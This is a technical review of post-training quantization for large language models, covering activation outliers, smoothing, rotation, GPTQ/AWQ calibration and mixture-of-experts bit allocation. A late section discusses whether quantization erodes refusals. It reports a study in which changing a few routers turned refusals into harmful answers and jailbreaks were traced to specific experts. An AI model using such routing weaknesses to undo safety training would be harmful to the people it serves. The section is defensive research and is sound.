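The network's design also affects outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that outliers formed with every standard kind of normalization tested, including one with no trainable weights. Removing normalization and making other changes to keep training stable greatly reduced them.

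They also traced outliers to Adam, the usual optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights during training). Adam adjusts the size of each weight's update separately. Rounding a standard 125-million-parameter OPT model to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4. With the new design and a different optimizer, perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87.

*The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) points to another source of outliers, an average offset that the activations share and that grows during training. This fits the finding that most outlier channels take values of one sign. If much of an outlier is a constant offset, a quantizer can subtract that offset before rounding.

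### Training models without outliers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several changes by training models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Training setup | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalization after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
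| Normalization replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Extra normalization removed most of the massive activations but left the attention sinks, so sinks do not require massive activations. A gate can reduce an attention head's output when that output isn't useful, so the head doesn't need a default token to attend to. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that such a gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and slightly improved perplexity. A good language model therefore seems to need neither massive activations nor sinks, although models trained in the usual way come to rely on them.

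Other groups changed the training objective or the optimizer. *TWEO* adds a term to the training loss that reduces the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20. Models trained this way work well when their weights and activations are quantized to 8 bits with one fixed scale per tensor, which is the simplest arrangement for hardware.

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the Muon optimizer with a simpler normalization and an extra projection of the token vectors. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens had almost no outliers. At 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The full combination seems necessary, since Muon alone did not remove enough of the outliers, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*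 (2026).

Fewer outliers do not guarantee a smaller loss of accuracy, however. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with different optimizers until they predicted text equally well, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. Of these optimizers, Muon gave the lowest ratio of largest to median activation and Shampoo the highest. At 1.5 billion parameters, the rounded Shampoo model averaged 63.9% accuracy on three tasks, compared with 62.5% for AdamW and 47.8% for Muon. Vlassis and colleagues explain that the ratio reflects the error a single layer introduces, but not how errors from earlier layers grow or shrink as they pass through the network.

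## SmoothQuant, rotation and the cost of spreading outliers

Most people who quantize a model did not train it, so they cannot prevent outliers during training. They can still change the values that the quantizer rounds. Dividing an activation channel by a factor and multiplying the matching weights by the same factor leaves the layer's output unchanged. SmoothQuant uses this to shrink outlier channels. Later methods rotate the activations, which spreads each outlier over many channels.

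### Moving outliers into the weights

In matrix form, SmoothQuant rests on the identity

$$Y = XW = \left(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\right)\left(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\right)$$

where diag(s) is a matrix with the factors s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factor s_i divides activation channel i and multiplies row i of the weights, which holds every weight that this channel meets. The software does this once, before rounding. It can usually fold the division into the weights of the preceding layer, so smoothing costs nothing when the model runs.

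Xiao and colleagues set the factor to

$$s_i=\frac{\max|X_i|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_i|^{1-\alpha}}$$

max|X_i| is the channel's largest magnitude on the calibration texts, and max|W_i| is the largest weight magnitude in the row. The exponent α controls how much of the unevenness moves into the weights. At α = 1, every activation channel has the same maximum, and all the differences between channels move into the weights. At α = 0, every row of weights has the same maximum, and the differences between rows move into the activations. At α = 0.5, each activation channel and its row of weights have the same maximum, the square root of max|X_i| times max|W_i|.

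Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 preserved accuracy on OPT-175B. Xiao and colleagues used 0.75 for GLM-130B, in which about 30% of the activations are outliers, and 0.85 to 0.9 for Llama-2 models.

### Results at 8 bits

SmoothQuant comes in three versions, all of which use one scale for each weight tensor. O1 and O2 compute activation scales as the model runs, O1 for each token and O2 for the whole tensor. O3 also uses one scale per activation tensor but fixes it in advance from calibration texts, which makes it the fastest. The table gives average accuracy on four tasks (a different set of four for GLM-130B) and the time OPT-30B takes to process four texts of 256 tokens.

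| Method | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B | GLM-130B | Time, OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 71.6% | 68.2% | 73.8% | 343 ms |
| Plain INT8, one scale per tensor | 32.3% | 64.2% | 26.9% | not reported |
| LLM.int8() | 71.4% | 68.0% | 73.8% | 388 ms |
| SmoothQuant O1 | 71.2% | 68.3% | 73.7% | 247 ms |
| SmoothQuant O2 | 71.1% | 68.4% | 72.5% | 240 ms |
| SmoothQuant O3 | 71.1% | 67.4% | 72.8% | 228 ms |

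SmoothQuant comes close to the accuracy of LLM.int8(). In this test, it ran faster than the 16-bit model, while LLM.int8() ran slower. Xiao and colleagues attribute the 0.8-point loss on BLOOM with SmoothQuant's O3 setting to differences between the calibration and test texts.

### The weak channel after smoothing

The two channels from the earlier example range over ±60 and ±0.2 and share a symmetric 8-bit scale. If the largest weight in each row is 0.6 and α = 0.5, the strong channel's factor is √(60/0.6) = 10 and the weak channel's is √(0.2/0.6), or about 0.58.

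| | Before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation, strong channel | 60 | 6 |
| Largest activation, weak channel | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Activation step | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Weak channel's activation steps on each side of zero | 0 | 7 |
| Largest weight, strong row | 0.6 | 6 |
| Largest weight, weak row | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Weight step | 0.0047 | 0.047 |
| Weak row's weight steps on each side of zero | 127 | 7 |

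The weak channel's activations gain resolution by a factor of 10/0.58, or about 17, and its weights lose resolution by the same factor. A separate weight scale for each output channel would not prevent this loss, because every output channel includes a weight from the strong row.

At 8 bits, the trade-off is worthwhile. Before smoothing, the weak channel contributed nothing to the output, however precise its weights were. After smoothing, its largest activation and its largest weight are each off by at most 7%, so their product is off by at most about 14%. But smoothing also raises the threshold below which weights in the weak row round to zero, from 0.0024 to about 0.04 in the original units. A pathway that combines weak activations with small weights may therefore still disappear.

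At 4 bits, the grid has seven steps on each side of zero, and the step after smoothing is 6/7, or 0.86. The weak channel's largest activation and largest weight, both 0.35, round to zero. No other α between 0 and 1 helps. Raising α makes the largest activation span more steps and the largest weight fewer, by the same factor, so the product of the two step counts stays at 7²/300, or 0.16. Both counts must be at least 0.5 to avoid rounding to zero, which requires a product of at least 0.25. At 8 bits the product is 54.

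### Why smoothing fails at 4 bits

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Rotated Runtime Smooth* that SmoothQuant raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B from 6.13 to about 800 with 4-bit weights and activations. They give three reasons. First, the outliers make the weights hard to round, as in the example. Second, the factors come from calibration texts and may not suit the text the model is processing. Third, some outliers occur in only a few tokens, so a single factor for the whole channel does not fit them.

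To test the calibration problem, Yi and colleagues computed the smoothing factors from the live activations instead. With 4-bit activations and 16-bit weights, this lowered perplexity from about 400 to 10.9. When the weights were also 4-bit, live factors were not enough if the outliers were still moved into the weights. Perplexity fell to 10.5 when the software left the weights unchanged and multiplied the factors back in during the matrix multiplication. The calibration problem and the transfer of outliers into the weights therefore both contribute to the failure.

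The third problem is harder to fix by scaling. Suppose a channel normally stays within ±1 but reaches 1,000 at one token. Dividing the channel by 1,000 brings its maximum down to 1 but also shrinks its ordinary values to within ±0.001. Other channels still reach 1 at the other tokens, so the 4-bit step is 0.14 and the channel rounds to zero everywhere except at the spike. Yi and colleagues call these lost values "victims". At α = 0.5 the effect is milder, because the factor grows only with the square root of the spike, but one unusual token can still round a channel to zero in the rest of the text, even if the channel's ordinary values are as large as those of its neighbours.

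*Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) measured the rounding error of individual layers in LLaMA2-7B at 4 bits. Smoothing usually made the activations more even than rotation did, but it also made the weights harder to round. Rotation generally gave the smaller error. In some layers, smoothing with α = 0.5 gave a larger error than no transformation, but raising α to 0.65–0.7 corrected this. The measurements come from a single text of 128 tokens.

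### Rotation

A rotation R changes the direction of a vector but not its length, and its transpose undoes it. A layer can therefore compute (XR)(RᵀW) instead of XW. Most methods use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. The smallest one is

$$H=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a token has the value 60 in the strong channel and 0.2 in the weak one. The rotated values are 60.2/√2 and 59.8/√2, or 42.57 and 42.28. The 8-bit step falls from 0.47 to 0.34, and the stored integers are 127 and 126. Rotating back gives 59.96 and 0.24, whereas without rotation the weak value would round to zero. At 4 bits, both rotated values round to 7 steps, and rotating back gives 60.2 and 0.

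The benefit grows with the number of channels. With 4,096 channels, an outlier of 60 contributes only 60/√4096, or about 0.94, to the magnitude of each rotated value.

Rotation also changes the kind of rounding error. Without it, a weak channel can round to zero at every token. After rotation, each channel holds a mixture of all the original ones. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* that this mixing reduces the correlation between the data and the rounding error. The error is then closer to random noise of equal strength in every direction.

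That helps signals that are spread thinly over many channels. In the earlier example, a thousand channels with the value 0.1 summed to zero after rounding because an outlier had set the step to 0.47. If a rotation first spreads that outlier over 4,096 channels, and the other channels are near zero, the 8-bit step is about 0.01 and the sum is roughly 100. Averaging does not help a signal confined to a single direction in this way, and noise still hides such a signal if it is weak enough.

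*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) showed how to rotate a whole model with little extra computation. Because rotation preserves length, it does not interfere with the normalization that many models use. QuaRot can therefore fold the rotation into the matrices that write to the residual stream and the reverse rotation into those that read from it. Folding does not work everywhere inside a layer. For example, the encoding of token positions prevents it for the queries and keys, so QuaRot rotates both as the model runs, which leaves the attention scores unchanged.

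With 4 bits for the weights, activations and KV cache, QuaRot raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.47 to 6.10 and that of Llama-2-70B from 3.32 to 3.79. Average accuracy on six tasks fell by 4.2 points for the 7B model and 1.1 points for the 70B model. Ashkboos and colleagues list a perplexity of 83.12 for SmoothQuant on the 7B model, but that figure uses plain rounding, while QuaRot's 6.10 depends partly on GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to offset each rounding error. With plain rounding, QuaRot's perplexity is 8.37.

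### Tokens with massive activations

Rotation can increase the error when one token has an extreme value. Czakó and colleagues found values above 1,000 in the inputs to the last feed-forward matrix of two layers in LLaMA2-7B, and in both layers rotation gave a larger error than no transformation. The two-channel example at 4 bits shows how this can happen. The weak value becomes zero with or without rotation, but only rotation changes the strong value, from 60 to 60.2.

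If a token has outliers o_i among d channels, the largest rotated value is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i |o_i|}{\sqrt d}$$

plus a small contribution from the ordinary values. Czakó and colleagues propose smoothing before rotation, which at α = 0.5 changes this to

$$\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{|o_i|\,\max|W_i|}{d}}$$

With one outlier of 1,000, a largest weight of 0.6 and 11,008 channels, as in these layers, the outlier's contribution falls from 9.5 to 0.23. Combining smoothing with rotation gave the lowest error in most cases, but the paper recommends it only for inputs to the last feed-forward matrix and does not test whether it improves perplexity.

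Two other results also point to a few unusual tokens. At 4 bits, Hadamard rotations work better than random ones in LLaMA models, but *DFRot* (2024) reports that the gap disappears if tokens with massive activations stay at 16 bits. Yi and colleagues first applied a rotation, which spreads a spike across its own token, and then computed smoothing factors at runtime. With 4-bit weights and activations, the perplexity of Llama-3-70B was 57.33 with rotation alone and 6.66 with both methods, compared with 2.80 at 16 bits.

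### Integer and floating-point formats

Rotation helps integer grids more than floating-point ones. On an integer grid, the error in a product of two vectors grows with the square of their crest factors (the largest value divided by the root mean square). Ordentlich and Polyanskiy show that this square can reach n for a vector with n channels, while a random rotation keeps its average below 2 ln n. For 4,096 channels, these limits are 4,096 and about 17.

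On a floating-point grid, a large value does not coarsen the step for small ones, and the error depends instead on

$$n\sum_i \frac{x_i^2}{\|x\|^2}\cdot\frac{y_i^2}{\|y\|^2}$$

where x is a token's activations and y the weights they meet. This number is high when large activations meet large weights. In one matrix of Llama-3-8B that Ordentlich and Polyanskiy examined, it was typically below 1, because large activations tended to meet small weights. Rotation destroyed this favourable arrangement and moved the number towards 1. It cut the INT8 error to about a third but raised the FP8 error by about 15%.

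The two-channel example shows the same reversal, because the rotation that preserves the weak value in INT8 erases it in FP8. Without rotation, FP8 stores the weak value as 0.201. After rotation, the two values are 42.57 and 42.28, and the FP8 step near the top of the grid is about 3. Both round to the same number, so rotating back gives zero for the weak channel. With thousands of channels the effect is much smaller, but a rotation can still turn a small value into a slight difference between larger ones, which floating point rounds more coarsely than small values.

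At 4 bits, rotation still helps the floating-point grid, but less than it helps the integer grid. Jokar rotated activations from a 1.1-billion-parameter model in groups of 128. The signal-to-noise ratio rose by 6.2 decibels for INT4, about as much as one extra bit would add, and by 2.8 decibels for FP4. After rotation, the two formats had almost the same ratio.

### What rotation does to small blocks

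Small blocks already confine an outlier's damage, so spreading the outlier across blocks can do harm. In *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rotated the whole vector and then used plain rounding to MXFP4. Rotation raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 7.08 to 13.09. It also worsened results for 4-bit integers in blocks of 32, but helped when a whole row shared a scale.

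If one of 4,096 channels holds an outlier of 60, a rotation over all of them adds 0.94 to the magnitudes in every block, including blocks whose values were all below 0.2. The rounding step in those blocks becomes about five times larger. In Llama-3-8B, Shao and colleagues found that rotation removed most of the activations above 3, about 1% of the total, but raised the share above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%. Rotation therefore reduces precision for weak channels in blocks of small values, though it may improve precision for equally weak channels that share a block with an outlier.

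Their remedy is to rotate within each block. An outlier of 60 then becomes 10.6 in each of its block's 32 channels, and the other blocks do not change. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) tested such rotations on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average, rotation in blocks of 32 raised accuracy by 1.17 points for MXFP4 and lowered it by 0.45 points for NVFP4. Frumkin and colleagues suggest that NVFP4's smaller blocks and more precise scales leave less error for rotation to correct.

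These averages do not show whether a rotation will help a particular model. The best NVFP4 build included a rotation for four of the six models. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, Egiazarian, Castro and colleagues (2025) also found a small benefit for NVFP4 when the rotation covered exactly one block of 16 values. For MXFP4, they got better results with rotations across 128 values than across 32, so extending a rotation beyond one block is not always harmful.

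Researchers also disagree about whether rotating the whole vector helps in MXFP4. Frumkin and colleagues found that it improved average accuracy, though by less than rotation within blocks. Shao and colleagues found a loss in all six models they tested with plain rounding. In another published comparison that Jokar reviews, plain rounding scored 6.4 points above a fixed full-length rotation and about the same as a learned one. Jokar regards the cause as an open question.

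Many released 4-bit models avoid the problems that come from spreading outliers. Jokar found that the leading mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026, which use only part of their weights for each token, have 4-bit weights without smoothing or rotation. The NVFP4 releases that also round activations do not mention rotation either. If one of these models loses a behaviour, rotation is unlikely to be the reason.

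## How calibration data decide which inputs bear the error

Smoothing and rotation change the numbers before a quantizer rounds them. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods for 4-bit weights, change how the quantizer rounds the weights. Both look for rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original on a set of calibration texts, but they do not correct for errors that would show up only on other inputs.

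### The calibration loss

Let E hold the errors in a layer's weights, with one row for each output and one column for each input. If the layer's input at calibration token t is the vector x_t, rounding changes the output by E x_t. The squared changes over all calibration tokens add up to the loss

$$\sum_t \|E x_t\|^2=\mathrm{tr}\left(E H E^{\top}\right),\qquad H=\sum_t x_t x_t^{\top}$$

H is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, often called the Hessian in this literature. If v_k are its eigenvectors and λ_k its eigenvalues, the loss splits into one term for each direction:

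$$\mathrm{tr}\left(E H E^{\top}\right)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\|E v_k\|^2$$

The eigenvalue λ_k measures how strongly the calibration texts activate direction v_k. When λ_k is close to zero, even a large error in that direction adds almost nothing to the loss.

### GPTQ and a two-input example

GPTQ rounds the weights one input column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the new output error as it can. If rounding column i leaves an error ε_i (the original weight minus the rounded one), each later weight in the same row changes by

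$$w_j \leftarrow w_j-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{[H^{-1}]_{ij}}{[H^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

where H covers only column i and the columns after it.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, both weights are 0.4, and the grid contains only whole numbers. Of 1,000 calibration tokens, 999 have the input (1, 1) and one has the input (1, −1). Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1000&998\\998&1000\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{loss}=999\,(e_1+e_2)^2+(e_1-e_2)^2$$

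Plain rounding turns both weights into 0. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, but then adds 0.998 × 0.4 to the second. This raises the second weight to about 0.8, which rounds to 1.

| | Rounded weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain rounding | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 639 |
| GPTQ | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 41 |

GPTQ cuts the loss by 94%, although its weights are further from the originals than those from plain rounding. It does this by moving most of the error into the direction that only one token uses. That token's output, which was exact after plain rounding, is now wrong by a whole step.

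A few more examples of the rare input would not change this result, because GPTQ rounds the second weight to 0 only if (1, −1) makes up more than 37.5% of the calibration tokens. A real layer has thousands of inputs and many more ways to keep the error low on both kinds of token, so the required share could be much smaller.

In *Any-Rate* (2026), which uses the same kind of update, compensation alone reduced the loss in layers of Qwen2.5-3B by nearly half (about 2.75 decibels).

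### How AWQ differs

AWQ rounds each weight without passing its error to the next. Like SmoothQuant, it multiplies an input channel's weights by a factor and divides the activations by the same factor. Because it keeps activations at 16 bits, it can choose the factor purely to protect the weights. If a channel's activation is 10, a weight error of 0.05 changes the output by 0.5. Doubling the weight before rounding and halving the activation halves the largest possible output error, provided that the rounding step stays the same.

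AWQ gives larger scaling factors to channels with larger activations on the calibration texts, and chooses the scaling strength that keeps the layer's output closest to the original. If a scaled weight becomes the largest in its group, the rounding step widens for every other weight in the group. Channels with small activations on the calibration texts then bear more of the error. This does little harm unless another kind of prompt produces large activations in one of those channels.

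### What the calibration texts contain

Calibration sets are usually small samples of general prose. *Any-Rate* uses 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, or about 262,000 tokens. *MoEQuant* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calibrates standard GPTQ and AWQ on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Neither collection consists of conversations with an assistant, so refusals should be scarce in both. An ordinary chat request could be as poorly represented as a harmful one, even if users send it often.

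Hu and colleagues' results for Mixtral-8x7B show how far calibration on Wikipedia carries over to other tasks. The method in the last row uses different calibration texts and weights some tokens more heavily than others.

| 4-bit weights | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit) | 3.84 | 6.87 | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| Plain rounding | 5.41 | 8.13 | 27.9% | 28.1% |
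| AWQ | 5.01 | 7.98 | 38.7% | 25.0% |
| GPTQ | 4.03 | 7.67 | 57.9% | 27.6% |
| GPTQ with new texts and weighting | 4.12 | 7.34 | 61.8% | 32.2% |

GPTQ recovered most of the lost mathematics score, even though its calibration texts came from Wikipedia, which contains few worked school problems. Some of that gain may come from a rotation that Hu and colleagues applied to the weights before GPTQ but not before plain rounding. Still, a behaviour does not have to appear in the calibration texts to survive, perhaps because the inputs it needs overlap with those of ordinary prose.

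On the programming test, however, neither method beat plain rounding when Wikipedia was the calibration text. The new texts and weighting brought the score almost back to its original level but made perplexity on WikiText-2 slightly worse. GPTQ therefore seems to fit its calibration texts partly by making larger errors on other inputs, but the gap between 27.6% and 32.2% is only about eight of the test's 164 problems.

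Drawing a new sample of calibration text matters less than changing the type of text. *Q-Strata* (2026) repeated its whole procedure on Qwen1.5-MoE with two new samples, and the three versions differed by at most 0.08 in perplexity. Rounding error can still damage a behaviour that every sample leaves out.

These comparisons measure perplexity and task accuracy, so they cannot show whether adding harmful prompts and refusals to the calibration texts would preserve refusals. To test this directly, researchers could quantize one model twice with the same method, adding those examples to only one of the calibration sets. They could then compare the two versions on harmful instructions, as *Q-resafe* (2025) does with quantized models and their originals.

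Adding a few refusals to the calibration set may have only a small effect, because the loss weights tokens only by the size of their inputs, while a refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A hundred added refusals would contribute only a hundred first tokens to a set of 262,000 tokens. They could still matter if refusal uses a direction that the other texts hardly use. Some quantizers, such as *Q-realign* (2026), instead restore safety training as part of quantization.

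### Experts that few calibration tokens reach

The clearest case of missing calibration data is in mixture-of-experts models, which replace the feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts, and each expert's H is based only on the tokens that reach it.

With n tokens, H covers at most n directions. If an expert has d inputs and gets fewer than d tokens, H is singular, so it lacks the inverse that GPTQ needs, and errors in at least d − n directions add nothing to the calibration loss. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of H makes it invertible, and *Any-Rate* normally adds 1% of the average diagonal entry. An error in a direction that no token uses then adds about 1% as much to the loss as the same error in a direction of average use.

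*Any-Rate* counted the calibration tokens that reached each of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model sends every token to eight of the 128 experts in a layer, and experts received about 16,000 tokens on average, but the median was only about 8,000. Of the 6,144 experts, 970 received fewer than 512 tokens, and one received none. Each expert's first matrices have 2,048 inputs, so for those 970 experts at least three-quarters of the input directions had no data.

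For experts with fewer than 512 tokens, *Any-Rate* adds the equivalent of 512 artificial tokens that use every direction equally. The method then penalises error in every direction, which brings it closer to plain rounding. With the experts at 2 bits, average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 70.3% to 66.5%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 68.0% to 54.8%, while no other task lost more than five points. The pattern is consistent with damage to rarely used knowledge, but the experiment does not show which experts caused the losses.

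Missing data can also affect models without experts. *Any-Rate* found matrices in an early layer of Qwen2.5-3B whose H was nearly singular, even though all 262,000 tokens passed through them.

### Bits for rarely used experts

Some quantizers also use calibration texts to decide how many bits each expert gets. According to *Q-Strata*, these methods tend to give fewer bits to experts that the calibration texts seldom activate. A rarely used expert can then have both a coarser grid and less data for choosing its rounded weights. *AlphaQ* (2026) applied one such method to Mixtral-8x7B with calibration texts from different domains. How often each expert was used varied considerably with the domain, and so did the number of bits it received.

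Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, argue for the opposite allocation. They analyse a simplified two-layer model that sorts sequences into two classes. In each class, one token identifies most of the examples and another identifies a small fraction α. They prove that experts which learn the rarer token produce weaker activations, and that the model's accuracy is more sensitive to rounding those experts. If these experts keep a higher precision, the others can lose

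$$\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

bits without reducing the model's accuracy on new examples. With α = 0.1, that is about three bits.

This result links rare use to weak signals, but only in a model where the rare token is essential for the right answer. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the idea on larger models, giving more bits mainly to experts whose router weights had changed least in training. Their theory associates these experts with rarer features. After fine-tuning, this method worked better than allocating bits by frequency of use. On the pretrained Mixtral, accuracy was about the same as with existing methods.

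### Balanced calibration

A simple remedy is to calibrate on texts that reach more of the experts. Hu and colleagues generate calibration texts with the model itself, favouring continuations to which it assigns high probability and that use the experts evenly. *EAQuant* (2025) keeps sampling ordinary text until every expert has at least twice the average number of tokens. The table gives average accuracy on each paper's own set of tasks.

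| Study | Model | Bits (weights, activations) | Usual texts | Balanced texts | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen-MoE-14B | 4, 16 | 49.00% | 49.59% | 51.20% |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4, 16 | 39.01% | 40.01% | 40.86% |
| Hu and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B | 4, 16 | 53.42% | 55.58% | 56.80% |
| *EAQuant* | OLMoE-7B | 4, 4 | 66.69% | 67.78% | 70.28% |
| *EAQuant* | OLMoE-7B | 3, 4 | 63.30% | 63.65% | 70.28% |
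| *EAQuant* | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 3, 4 | 62.75% | 62.86% | 69.44% |

The gains in *EAQuant* are small and come from balancing alone. Hu and colleagues' gains also come from changing the loss to give more weight to tokens for which the router relies heavily on the expert. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, they attribute an improvement of nearly 1.3% to the balanced texts alone and about 2% to the weighting alone.

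The largest gain was in Mixtral, which is surprising if a shortage of tokens is the main problem. Mixtral sends each token to two of only eight experts, so the average expert sees a quarter of all calibration tokens. The weighting, or the use of text generated by the model itself, may explain more of the gain than the balancing.

At least one developer uses a similar approach for a released model. The report on the medical model *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes calibrating its 4-bit build on the model's own replies to prompts from many domains, which activate nearly all of the model's expert subnetworks. It describes the build's benchmark results as near-lossless.

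### A rare decision that depends on a few experts

Average accuracy may miss damage to an expert that matters at only one point in a reply. In *RTAQ*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied one such point, when a reasoning model stops thinking and begins its answer. At about 2 bits per expert weight, many models keep reasoning or repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Choi and colleagues found 223 experts, about 2% of the total, that the router selects at least 80% of the time just before the model stops reasoning. On average, the router selects 83% of this group at that point but only 5–7% during the rest of the reasoning. When the researchers blocked these experts in the full-precision model, the share of science questions on which it finished reasoning fell from 98% to 60%. Blocking random experts that the router selects equally often had no such effect.

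The usual measures of sensitivity to rounding average over all tokens, and these 223 experts ranked only somewhat above the middle on most of them. Choi and colleagues therefore kept the experts at 3 bits and compared this with keeping other groups of the same size at 3 bits. They tested each version on a set of programming problems, with all versions averaging 2.02 bits. The original model finished reasoning in 97.2% of its replies.

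| Experts kept at 3 bits | Replies that finish reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| Experts used when reasoning ends | 90.1% | 70.2% |
| Random experts | 81.4% | 68.4% |
| Most frequently used experts | 86.3% | 68.7% |
| Experts ranked highest by a standard sensitivity measure | 82.2% | 66.4% |

The advantage over protecting the most frequently used experts was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and accuracy barely changed. But at 1.63 bits, protecting the 223 experts raised accuracy from 22.7% to 34.6%.

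This is good evidence that a quantizer guided by averages can neglect experts that control a brief but important decision. Refusal could be vulnerable in the same way, since it also depends on a few tokens. But these experiments used far fewer bits than typical 4-bit builds and did not test refusals.

### Whether safety depends on particular experts

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, cite earlier studies suggesting that safety often depends on a small group of experts or neurons. In that earlier work, changing a few routers turned refusals into harmful answers. They also looked for experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral that the router uses more often for successful jailbreaks (prompts rewritten to get past a model's refusals) than for the original requests, which the model refuses.

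They then trained only these experts to refuse, and adjusted the router afterwards so that jailbreaks followed the same routes as the original requests. The resulting models resisted nearly all the single-message jailbreaks in the tests. Training a limited set of experts can therefore strengthen refusal, but these experts may not have produced the model's ordinary refusals, since the researchers selected them because they were active when refusal failed.

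None of these experiments connects the two findings. The work on rarely used experts measures accuracy, perplexity or the end of reasoning, while Liang and colleagues study fine-tuning rather than quantization. The experiments also do not show that safety-related experts get few calibration tokens, and a general shortage is unlikely in a model like Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer. A direct test would be to count the calibration tokens that reach these experts, round only their weights, and compare the refusals lost with those lost by rounding other experts that get equally few tokens.

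## How errors travel through the layers and change a decision

GPTQ and AWQ limit each layer's error separately, but in a running model each layer also receives the errors of the layers before it. A reply changes only if the combined error gives a different token the highest score.

### What a layer does to an error

Let z_l be a token's residual vector after layer l of the full-precision model, and f_l(z) what that layer adds to an input z. Tildes mark the same quantities in the quantized build. The error e_l, the difference between the two residual vectors, is

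$$e_l=e_{l-1}+\left[f_l(\tilde z_{l-1})-f_l(z_{l-1})\right]+\left[\tilde f_l(\tilde z_{l-1})-f_l(\tilde z_{l-1})\right]$$

The first term is the old error, which stays in the residual stream. The first bracket is the layer's response to a slightly wrong input, which can enlarge the old error or partly cancel it. The second bracket is new error from the layer's own rounded numbers.

If each of 32 layers added a rounding error of the same size and passed earlier errors on unchanged, the total error would be about √32, or 5.7, times that of one layer if the errors were independent, and 32 times if they all pointed the same way. Real layers also alter the errors they receive, which can push the total outside this range.

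Normalization also affects how much an error matters. Many current models use RMSNorm:

$$h=\gamma\odot\frac{z}{\mathrm{RMS}(z)}$$

RMS(z) is the root mean square of the vector's channels, and γ holds one trained weight per channel. Dividing by RMS(z) scales the error and the signal by about the same factor, so the effect of an inherited error depends on its size relative to the vector that contains it. An error of length 1 is 1% of a vector of length 100 but 4% of a vector of length 25.

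New error from rounded weights grows instead with the length of the normalized vector h.

### Why different methods damage the same texts

In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether different rounding methods damage different texts. They rounded the weights of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits. Besides GPTQ and AWQ, they used NormalFloat, whose unevenly spaced grid suits normally distributed weights, and EfficientQAT, which fine-tunes the model with rounding in place. They measured how much rounding raised the average negative log-probability per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on 10,000 web documents.

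Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors on individual documents had an average correlation of 0.82, although the average for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.66. Of the documents in the worst tenth for either method in a pair, 51% were in the worst tenth for both, compared with about 5% by chance.

NormalFloat needs no calibration texts, yet it worsened performance on mostly the same documents as GPTQ and AWQ. Much of a document's vulnerability therefore seems to come from the original model. All the test documents were ordinary web text, so calibration could still matter more for unusual inputs.

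The vulnerable documents had short residual vectors. In the last layer, the correlation between the length of a document's residual vector in the original model and its error at 3 bits ranged from −0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B to −0.80 for Llama3-70B. This is surprising, because large activations should multiply weight errors more than small ones do.

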